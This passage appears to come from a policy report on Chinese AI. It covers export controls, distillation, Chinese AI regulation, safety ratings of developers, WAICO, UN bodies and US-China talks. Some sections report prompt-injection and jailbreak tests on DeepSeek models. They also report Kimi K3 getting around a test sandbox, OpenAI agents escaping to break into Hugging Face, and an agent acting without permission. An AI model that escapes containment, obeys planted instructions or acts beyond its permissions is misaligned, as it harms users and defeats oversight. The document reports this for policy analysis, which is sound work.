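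The best Chinese models were probably trained at least partly on export-banned Nvidia chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the published weights of several of them for traces of the hardware used. Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that DePue found signs of Blackwell chips in DeepSeek's V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. The White House's Michael Kratsios, citing American intelligence, had already said that Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips. But weights can't reveal where the chips were located. If they were in Malaysia, the developer may not have broken any rule that was being enforced at the time.

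### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS released a rule against these rentals on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out its main parts:

1. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips or servers to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre gives certain foreign companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule covers companies that have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia, Iran or North Korea.
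2. The supplier must find out who the data centre's customers are. BIS expects it to keep records of the centre's own checks, including checks on who owns or controls each customer. If a centre refuses to answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).
3. The duty continues after delivery. A data centre that later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold needs permission, even for chips it already has. Centres that were doing so before the rule have 90 days to get a licence, which means until 17 February 2027.
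4. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever the data centre's customers are, because the US government sees a higher risk there that someone will divert them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports.

The first provision described in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) does not cover computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos, so a Chinese shopping or video company can still rent computing for that purpose. The paper also lists a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

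The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives 750. Voice of America gives 330 advanced Nvidia chips, which fits the B200, a Blackwell chip that scores about 36,000.

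A developer that rented exactly this much and achieved 40 per cent of the maximum speed would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, or about seven months to repeat the training of Kimi K2.5. The threshold is therefore low enough to obstruct frontier training but leaves room for smaller work. BIS adds together data centres that share workloads, but a company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected centres. This would suit experiments or serving customers better than training one large model, because the chips training a model must exchange data constantly.

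The rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers from Congress. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January, but the Senate has not. BIS now maintains that rentals to Chinese companies have been unlawful since 2023, which will surprise data centres that relied on its earlier advice. ChinaTechNews makes the opposite complaint, that BIS still licenses only the hardware and not the rental.

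The next day, Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, accused Washington of overstretching the idea of national security and said the measures broke understandings between the two countries, according to Voice of America. He promised "necessary measures" without naming any. Trump was then on his way to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Chinese AI companies had been trying to reserve capacity abroad ahead of the rule, The Tech Portal reported, so its full effect won't be visible until the 90 days have passed.

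### Distillation

A follower needs know-how as well as chips. It can learn from the leaders' models by distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

A developer with full access to the teacher can see the probability it gives to every possible next token and train the student to match. A paying customer of a closed model usually sees only the text, so they send in prompts, collect the answers, and train the student to make those answers more likely. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂, …, training minimises −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where p is the probability the student gives each token, given the prompt and the preceding tokens.

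Training a smaller model on a stronger model's output can transfer a great deal of ability if the smaller model already has a good foundation. In January 2025 DeepSeek used its R1 model to write about 800,000 examples and trained smaller models on them. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition. The same model scored 47 per cent when it learned by trial and error instead, which needs far more compute.

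Distillation transfers only what the prompts draw out of the teacher model. Researchers at Berkeley found in 2023 that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style well but improved little on tasks that the examples did not cover. The makers of closed models also withhold the parameters and usually hide most of the reasoning. The developer still has to train the student's base model and find chips to run the finished product.

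In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, NDTV Profit reported. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI and US officials have made similar accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot.

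If each exchange gave 1,000 tokens of text, the three companies would have collected 16 billion tokens. Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 base model on about 15.5 trillion, roughly a thousand times as many, so the exchanges could not have replaced that stage of training. But 16 million exchanges is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek needed in its own experiment, so they could have contributed a lot to later training in skills such as programming and tool use.

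Anthropic competes with all three companies and has campaigned for tighter export controls. Its evidence comes from its own account records, which outsiders can't inspect. DeepSeek's researchers responded to an earlier charge from OpenAI in 2025, when the journal *Nature* reviewed their paper on R1. They said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages in their training data contained text those models had written. This reply can't settle Anthropic's claim, which concerns accounts opened deliberately.

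### Do export controls slow China down?

Supporters of the controls point to China's shortage of compute. Chinese developers have turned away subscribers and delayed models for lack of chips, and SMIC can't mass-produce modern AI processors. Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress told Expansión that the United States would have gained 31 times as much AI computing power as China if it had stopped all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and nobody had smuggled any. Smuggling has not stopped, so that figure is an upper bound.

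Jensen Huang has argued the reverse. He says AI work can run in parallel, so China can use its cheap electricity to run many weaker chips together. ChinaTalk replies that China makes fewer AI chips as well as worse ones, and that they are split among competing companies. ChinaTalk is right on current numbers. Huang has sales at stake, and Nvidia lobbied against the November rule.

The more serious, longer-term objection is that by cutting off Nvidia, Washington gave Huawei a captive market and sped up the growth of a separate Chinese chip industry. There is some evidence for this. Beijing now steers companies away from American chips that Washington is willing to sell, and Alibaba designs its own. But China set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls, and its reluctance to buy H200s suggests that loosening the controls would no longer stop the effort.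 The controls may be slowing China's AI today while also strengthening its chipmakers for the 2030s. The evidence that they slow China's AI is much better, partly because that effect is easier to measure.

A separate chip industry would matter for an international limit because outsiders would find its chips harder to count. Nvidia publishes its sales, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* uses such disclosures to estimate that American AI chip sales totalled about 20 million H100-equivalents between 2022 and 2025. The high estimate is twice the low one for Huawei's flagship chip and more than five times the low one for smuggled chips, even though Nvidia designed most of the smuggled chips. The export controls have therefore already made part of China's compute harder to track by moving Nvidia chips onto the black market. The November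 rule makes rented chips easier to track, since data centres must now record who uses them.

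## What rules do these developers follow at home, and how safe are their models?

Chinese companies must satisfy a regulator before they offer a chatbot to the public, which no general American law requires. The regulator mainly checks whether the model's answers are politically and socially acceptable. Rules on dangerous capabilities and loss of human control are newer, and most are voluntary.

### What Chinese law requires

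The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, enforces most of the country's AI rules, often with other ministries. According to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, a client briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, rules took effect for recommendation algorithms in March 2022, deepfakes in January 2023 and generative AI in August 2023.

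The 2023 rules apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Providers must assess a service's security and register it with the CAC before launch if it could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers nearly every chatbot. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

A 2024 technical standard sets out the assessment. The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the state, discrimination and breach of copyright. Testers put at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer, so a company can't pass by blocking everything. The standard mentions self-replicating AI and help with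 biological weapons only as long-term risks for providers to bear in mind, and it sets no test for either.

The 2023 rules also exempt anyone who develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore train a model well beyond the present frontier and use it internally without a security assessment.

Since September 2025, providers have also had to label what their models generate. Some labels must be visible or audible, such as a notice on a video, and others go into the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check the metadata for these labels and tell users when they find one. The CAC issued the rules with the police, industry and broadcasting authorities. The rules are meant to limit fraud and misinformation, so they have little to do with catastrophic risk.

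Amendments that took effect in January 2026 added AI to China's Cybersecurity Law. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. Monitoring and supervision could cover catastrophic risk, but the article assigns all these tasks to the government and gives developers no specific duty.

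China's rules on human-like AI services, such as AI companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. Five agencies issued them, including the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). According to Latham & Watkins, a provider must assess a service's safety and report to the regulator's provincial branch before launch, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. The rules also ban AI partners for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. *China's new AI rules*, from the privacy association IAPP, links the rules to worries about emotional dependence, manipulation and psychological harm. Because the thresholds are based on user numbers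 rather than capability, a weak but popular companion app gets more scrutiny under these rules than a powerful model with few users.

Two other measures from 2026 come closer to addressing catastrophic risk. In March, several regulators jointly issued measures on ethics review for organisations that work on AI. In May, the CAC, the planning agency and the industry ministry published a policy on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the policy lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should retain the final decision. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which could matter more than the policy if it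 includes pass-or-fail tests for developers.

### The voluntary layer

The government's broadest account of AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not binding. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, drafts it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

Loss of human control has become more prominent with each version of TC260's framework. The first, in 2024, contained a short passage on AI that might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take power from people. The second, in 2025, had five levels of risk. It also included a warning about losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, as Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, noted. In the preface to the third, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee writes that AI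 already shows signs of improving itself. It calls for vigilance over whether people will still be able to foresee and control the speed and direction of progress. An appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up about a sixth of the document. But the committee also calls promoting AI innovation the first priority.

Specialists disagree about how much this language reveals. *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum at Stanford University, questions whether official references to "loss of control" reflect concern about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The third framework's passage on self-improvement weakens that doubt, at least about the committee that wrote it. Chinese experts also disagree about urgency. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control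 a medium-to-low priority because the think tank considered it unlikely in the near term.

In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed the safety commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed trade body. They promised to have safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and be more open about risks. A later version added a promise to assess misuse in "frontier fields", which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) treats as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. The commitments are broader than the Seoul commitments and don't include a pledge to stop developing a model that is too dangerous.

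The most specific Chinese document on catastrophic risk comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise based in Beijing and Singapore. They published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and have since updated it. It has two kinds of threshold:

- A yellow line is an early warning. A developer whose model approaches one should add protections and oversight before going further.
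- A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, such as making it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. Crossing one can lead to restrictions on further development or on release.

Shanghai AI Laboratory tested leading models in seven risk areas. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that none crossed a red line. None crossed a yellow line for cyber attacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most crossed the one for persuasion and manipulation. These results are from mid-2025, so they don't show whether newer models are safe. In August 2026 Concordia announced that the indices on its risk-monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

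Zhipu became directly involved in November 2026, when three of its staff worked with Concordia on a companion document for open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Many of the original protocols rely on the developer being able to restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a model, which it can't do once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that tests before release should raise an alarm at a lower level of capability. They judge the danger by where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope. They leave loss of control off the list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

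Both documents are voluntary, but they give developers something to copy. Zhipu's co-authorship also makes it easier to criticise the company if it later releases a model without doing what its staff recommended.

### How the companies compare

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven independent experts then graded nine companies on a scale with a maximum score of 4.3.

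| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | US (UK-based) | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | D |
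| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- |

The three Chinese companies average 0.74 and the five American ones 1.78, but the two groups overlap. The gap is widest on risk assessment, where the reviewers found almost nothing to grade at the Chinese companies. In the current harms category, which includes safety benchmark scores and records of real incidents, Zhipu and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI. No company earned more than a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe, and all three Chinese companies failed.

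The index partly measures how much companies publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that, because its evidence is mostly public, it is hard to tell a company that does little from one that publishes little. This probably counts against Chinese companies, which must send assessments to regulators but don't have to publish them, while laws in California and the EU push American companies to publish safety frameworks. Five of the ten information-sharing indicators also measure whether a company has taken part in a particular initiative: the G7 reporting scheme, the EU code, the Seoul commitments, the institute's own survey, or a 2025 statement against superintelligence. A developer outside Western-led frameworks will tend to lose marks on these indicators however carefully it tests its models.

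Publicity can't explain the whole difference. None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework by June, although all three had signed industry commitments. One reviewer dismissed those commitments as generic. The reviewers thought the Chinese grades largely reflected the regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. The leading American companies had frameworks, but they had weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous.

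Testing the models directly avoids the problem of publicity. In 2025 CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, built agents on several models and planted malicious instructions in the material the agents worked with. Agents using R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents using leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. CAISI also made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique, a way of getting around safeguards. DeepSeek's model answered 94 per cent of these requests, while the American models used for comparison answered 8 per cent.

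R1-0528 is now an old model, but the weakness has persisted. *Security Stress Test*, by the research group FAR.AI, found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro refused harmful requests made directly but its safeguards were easy to get around. That is roughly what you would expect if developers mainly prepare for an official assessment made up of plain questions.

In July 2026, the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 also failed to stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations in tests by UK AISI and CAISI. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results can't show which company's safeguards work better. The Standard adds that Kimi K3 got around a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, at the UK institute in August. American developers also had failures in 2026, including one in July, when escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform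 Hugging Face. Weaker restrictions can help defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face analysed that attack with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 because more tightly restricted American models proved less useful for the job.

Chinese developers' disclosures about their own models are uneven. In its 2025 *Nature* paper, DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, comparable to an OpenAI model from May 2024, and said that an external filtering system raised it considerably. People who run the downloaded weights have no such filter unless they build one. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited Alibaba with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and thought it had properly handled an incident in which an agent acted without permission.

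Practice seems to be changing. Zhipu delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) is less flattering about the same release, reporting that Chinese companies were tuning open models to be better at cyber tasks while some American companies slowed down. Both accounts can be true, since Zhipu promoted the model's skill at finding software flaws and also held back its weights. In October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot had restricted Kimi's use for cyber attacks. Concordia works with Chinese developers and helped write the frameworks it wants them to adopt, so it is well informed but not independent.

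### Russia, the Gulf states and India

The other states have fewer rules for advanced models, and none has a binding rule aimed at catastrophic risk from them. Russia relies on its national strategy, special legal regimes for experiments and a voluntary ethics code from 2021, which Sber and Yandex signed. The UAE has a non-binding AI charter alongside its data protection law, and G42 published its own frontier safety framework in 2025 after signing the Seoul commitments. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority has issued voluntary ethics principles. India told companies in March 2024 to get government permission before releasing untested models, but dropped the requirement two weeks later. It decided against a separate AI law for now in its 2025 guidelines, but since February 2026 platforms have had to label synthetic content. The Future of Life Institute graded no developer from these four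 countries, so there is much less independent evidence about how safe their models are.

### Unregulated, or regulated for other ends?

Chinese developers are regulated, though some Western critics treat them as if they were not. They need official clearance to launch a public chatbot, they must label their outputs, and regulators can order a service offline. In these respects they have less freedom than their American competitors.

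The better criticism is that China regulates AI for other purposes. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political goals remain central, and that freer societies would consider important parts of the official idea of safety unsafe. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), written after a visit to China's main AI conference, concludes that laboratories treat safety as compliance and that regulators concentrate more on content than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

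That criticism fits the binding rules well, but the newer documents on agents and self-improvement less well. Political control and public safety also overlap, because a model that reliably refuses to help terrorists serves both. But the models do not refuse reliably when someone tries to get around their safeguards.

If companies mostly do what the regulator asks, their safety work depends heavily on its requirements. The CAC could add tests for biological or cyber capabilities to the assessment companies already have to pass, and companies would probably run them. But the CAC carries out that assessment when a product is ready for the public. To enforce a limit on training, the government would need a rule that applied during development. The ethics reviews and the planned standard for agents are the closest it has come to such a rule.

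## Which international arrangements have these states built or joined?

Other governments have no say in the rules that Chinese regulators set and no right to check whether developers follow them. They could get both only through an international arrangement. China now takes part in three: the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it founded in Shanghai in 2026; a pair of United Nations bodies; and direct talks with the United States. None has yet produced a cap on AI development or a way to check whether countries comply with one.

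### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a set of principles called the Global AI Governance Initiative. In the text, later submitted to a UN commission, China (2025) gives development and security equal weight, calls on states to reach consensus through dialogue, and supports discussing an international institution for AI within the UN framework. On 26 July 2025 the Chinese government proposed an organisation of its own, which the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presents as a response to developing countries that want to close the digital divide.

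Twenty-nine states signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the ceremony and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But Caixin Global (2026) reports that WAICO is an independent body outside the UN system, so it isn't quite the institution described in the 2023 text.

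Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* counts ten African and twelve Asian founders of WAICO, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Qianlong (2026) reported that eight more states, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at the end of July. By November the Chinese foreign ministry put the total at 38, according to Yicai (2026). The United States, India, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and all EU members are absent from both the list of founders in 360.ru (2026) and the eight later signatories. China is therefore the only state in WAICO that could, within a year or two, exceed a limit set at today's frontier.

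States can sign the WAICO agreement without choosing a bloc. Kenya signed it and is also a founding member of the Western-led network of AI safety institutes. Serbia and Georgia, which also signed, belong to the Council of Europe.

WAICO's stated aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, also lists wider access to AI technologies and services as an aim. A summary of the draft agreement in the Kazakh outlet Zakon.kz (2026) mentions common approaches to governance, standards and safe development, but only for civilian purposes, so a dangerous model built in a state's military programme would presumably fall outside WAICO's remit.

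Many members probably joined for the practical benefits. Kazakhstan said it wanted to draw on other countries' experience, get help building its own capabilities, and narrow the technology gap. The day after the signing, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). In the same speech, he said AI must stay under human control and objected to governments stretching the idea of national security to cover it.

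WAICO has two organs, a Council that makes the decisions and a Secretariat. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, suggests that the organisation could adopt legally binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty, though this is not yet planned. He argues that the UN could then hardly leave WAICO out of its own work on AI. The Chinese, Russian and Kazakh accounts of the agreement mention no cap on training, no right to inspect a laboratory and no duty to report a large training run or an accident. The tasks listed in Klerk.ru (2026) are to share experience and technology, align national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and bring AI into industry and medicine. Members could add duties of restraint later, but only if they came to want something quite different from what attracted them to WAICO.

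It is also unclear whether the agreement is in force. Xinhua reported that China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, and the Chinese foreign ministry said that China was the first to ratify. Russia's government accepted it by 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Vesti (2026). China is the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty and records who has joined. Klerk.ru reports that the agreement enters into force on 26 November, but gives the same date for the Russian decree, so this may only be when it took effect in Russian law. Neither government's announcement gave the number of ratifications required. On 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry was still talking about preparations to get the organisation running.

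China and Russia also discuss AI in two older groups, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and India belongs to both. The Shanghai group's text, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, covers investment, technical standards and safe and responsible AI. Members fund one another's projects voluntarily and must respect national sovereignty. The United States accepted much the same terms in the New Delhi declaration, so large states on both sides seem willing to cooperate on AI as long as it doesn't commit them to anything.

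### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

UN members agreed in September 2024 to create two bodies on AI, and the General Assembly set them up without a vote in August 2025:

- **The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI** has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They publish a yearly summary of research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. It must be relevant to policy but not prescriptive, so the panel can describe a danger but can't recommend a particular limit.
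- **The Global Dialogue on AI Governance** is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and researchers discuss the subject. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The Dialogue cannot make rules.

Like WAICO, both bodies deal only with civilian AI. States therefore have to discuss military AI elsewhere, at the REAIM summits or bilaterally.

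The American position on the UN's role has changed more than the Chinese one. In March 2024 the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which China co-sponsored. That July China led a resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored. The Assembly adopted both by consensus. In September 2025 the White House's Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that his government rejected global governance of AI. At UN meetings that week, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called for an open and non-discriminatory environment for technology and opposed "unilateralism and protectionism", a phrase Beijing often uses for measures such as American export controls.

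In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its AI panel by 117 votes to 2. China, Russia, many developing countries and America's main allies voted in favour. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The United States was nearly alone in opposing this UN role in AI, which does not fit the usual description of a split between Western-led frameworks and the rest. A yes vote committed states only to receiving a report, so the result does not show that 117 states want limits on AI.

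At the UN, developing countries have mostly spoken about being left out. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries belonged to none of the seven international AI governance initiatives it examined. Guterres made the same complaint on their behalf at the launch of WAICO, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table". At both the UN and WAICO, their governments have asked for training, computing power and access to models more often than for limits on the leading developers. This explains why China's offer attracts them, and why an international limit would need to offer something to states that have no frontier developer to restrain.

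The UN will review the new bodies in 2028. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) asks whether they could warn of an approaching catastrophe and broker the cooperation needed to prevent it. The paper advises governments to use the two bodies for what they offer, not for what people hope they might become. The panel is probably the useful part for an international limit, because states would have to agree on when AI had become too dangerous to develop further. Beijing might trust an assessment by a panel that includes Chinese scientists more than one by CAISI.

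### The US-China talks

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but reached no agreement. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published their statement, and an official Chinese summary of the meeting included similar language. The understanding is not a treaty, and it doesn't prevent either military from using AI to detect an attack or recommend a response, either of which could influence a leader who has only minutes to decide.

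Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. They agreed on an AI alert system at the second summit, according to Reuters in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which also links the two summits to tariff cuts, farm purchases and new boards for trade and investment. Under the agreement, according to a White House fact sheet reported by Berkowitz in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the two sides would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and set up a communication channel for incidents.

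According to the White House, China and the United States had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But China's statement of 26 September called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), and Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the other term. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, whereas the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. The two governments have not settled which technology they are discussing, so they could later disagree about whether an incident with an ordinary model is covered.

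On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a fuller agenda and said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command. Six days later the US government published its rule on rented chips, but Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

Bessent reported the main result on American television the next day. He said that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and he described the agreement in at least three ways, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes:

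| Bessent's wording | What it would cover |
|---|---|
| Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes | Everything, including a single drone's choice of target |
| AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Large actions, from start to finish |
| No "major military operation" should begin without a human involved | Only the decision to launch a large operation |

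The first of Bessent's three versions would forbid weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. The third would allow them once a commander had started the operation. All three go further than the Lima understanding because they also apply to conventional war, but the evidence for them is weaker. Both governments put the Lima understanding in writing in 2024. The public evidence for Shenzhen is one American official's spoken account, and the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne includes no Chinese confirmation or agreed text. China may well accept the principle, since it accepted the nuclear version and Xi has called for human control of AI in general, but we can't infer which of the three versions it accepted, if any.

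The fourth Trump-Xi meeting of the year is due in mid-December in Miami, at a summit of the G20 group of large economies. AsiaOne expects them to discuss tariffs and the trade truce. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting from "a very realistic point of view". If the presidents do return to AI, publishing a text on Shenzhen with matching American and Chinese wording would be an easy first step.

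### What the incident channel still needs

The channel is the most practical of these agreements, but it is not yet a working system. A hotline for AI needs at least the following:

1. **A trigger.** Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what the two sides would tell each other. Experts who spoke to the American broadcaster VOA disagreed. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they would have met Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's.
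2. **People to answer.** Triolo thinks the channel needs dedicated technical staff, either at the existing safety institutes or at new regulators. Neither government has publicly named anyone for this work. A message about a runaway agent would be of little use if it reached a diplomat who had to look for an engineer.
3. **Companies that report.** A government can't pass on what it does not know, so Triolo argues that both need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents. Each has part of this. California has required the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency since January 2026, and since November 2025 Chinese network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. Neither rule was written for an alert to a rival government.
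4. **Protection for secrets.** A detailed warning could reveal how a model works or where a company's defences are weak. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how the two sides handle such information.

Even a complete channel would not limit AI development. Neither government has accepted a cap on training or chips, or agreed to let the other check what its laboratories do. The sender of an alert can only report something that has already gone wrong, and must first notice it and choose to be honest.

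### Groundwork or substitute?

People who see these steps as groundwork say governments have to start somewhere. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called a conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit". The Cold War offers some support for this view. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty against most nuclear tests less than two months later. The hotline didn't cause the treaty, which negotiators had been working on for years. Both followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened the two governments.

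Sceptics counter that small agreements let governments look responsible while they carry on as before. Both governments have given them grounds for this view. When Trump agreed to the channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In November Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military understanding, but he also called keeping the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. China rejected American calls to slow down. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear, though he still sees the talks as useful for building confidence.

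Hotlines can also fail when governments need them. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart, although the equipment worked. Governments might be more willing to talk about an AI accident if it endangered both sides, but neither would want to admit to an attack that might have been deliberate.

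The evidence so far fits the sceptical view somewhat better, because the talks have added topics but no obligations. But the sceptics are probably wrong to treat the talks as worthless. If the talks led both governments to require incident reports from their own companies, officials in Washington and Beijing would know much more about what happens inside frontier laboratories, and they would need that knowledge to enforce a limit. The reporting rules would also remain useful at home even if the two presidents stopped speaking.

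## How do foreign developers figure in the argument for racing?

American officials who oppose limits on AI development usually give China as the reason. They are making the race argument, the claim that a country must not slow its AI development because a rival would continue and overtake it. The full argument needs four premises:

1. Rivals will continue if we stop.
2. They are close enough behind us for this to matter.
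3. It would be worse if they won than if we did.
4. Our speed adds less risk than it removes.

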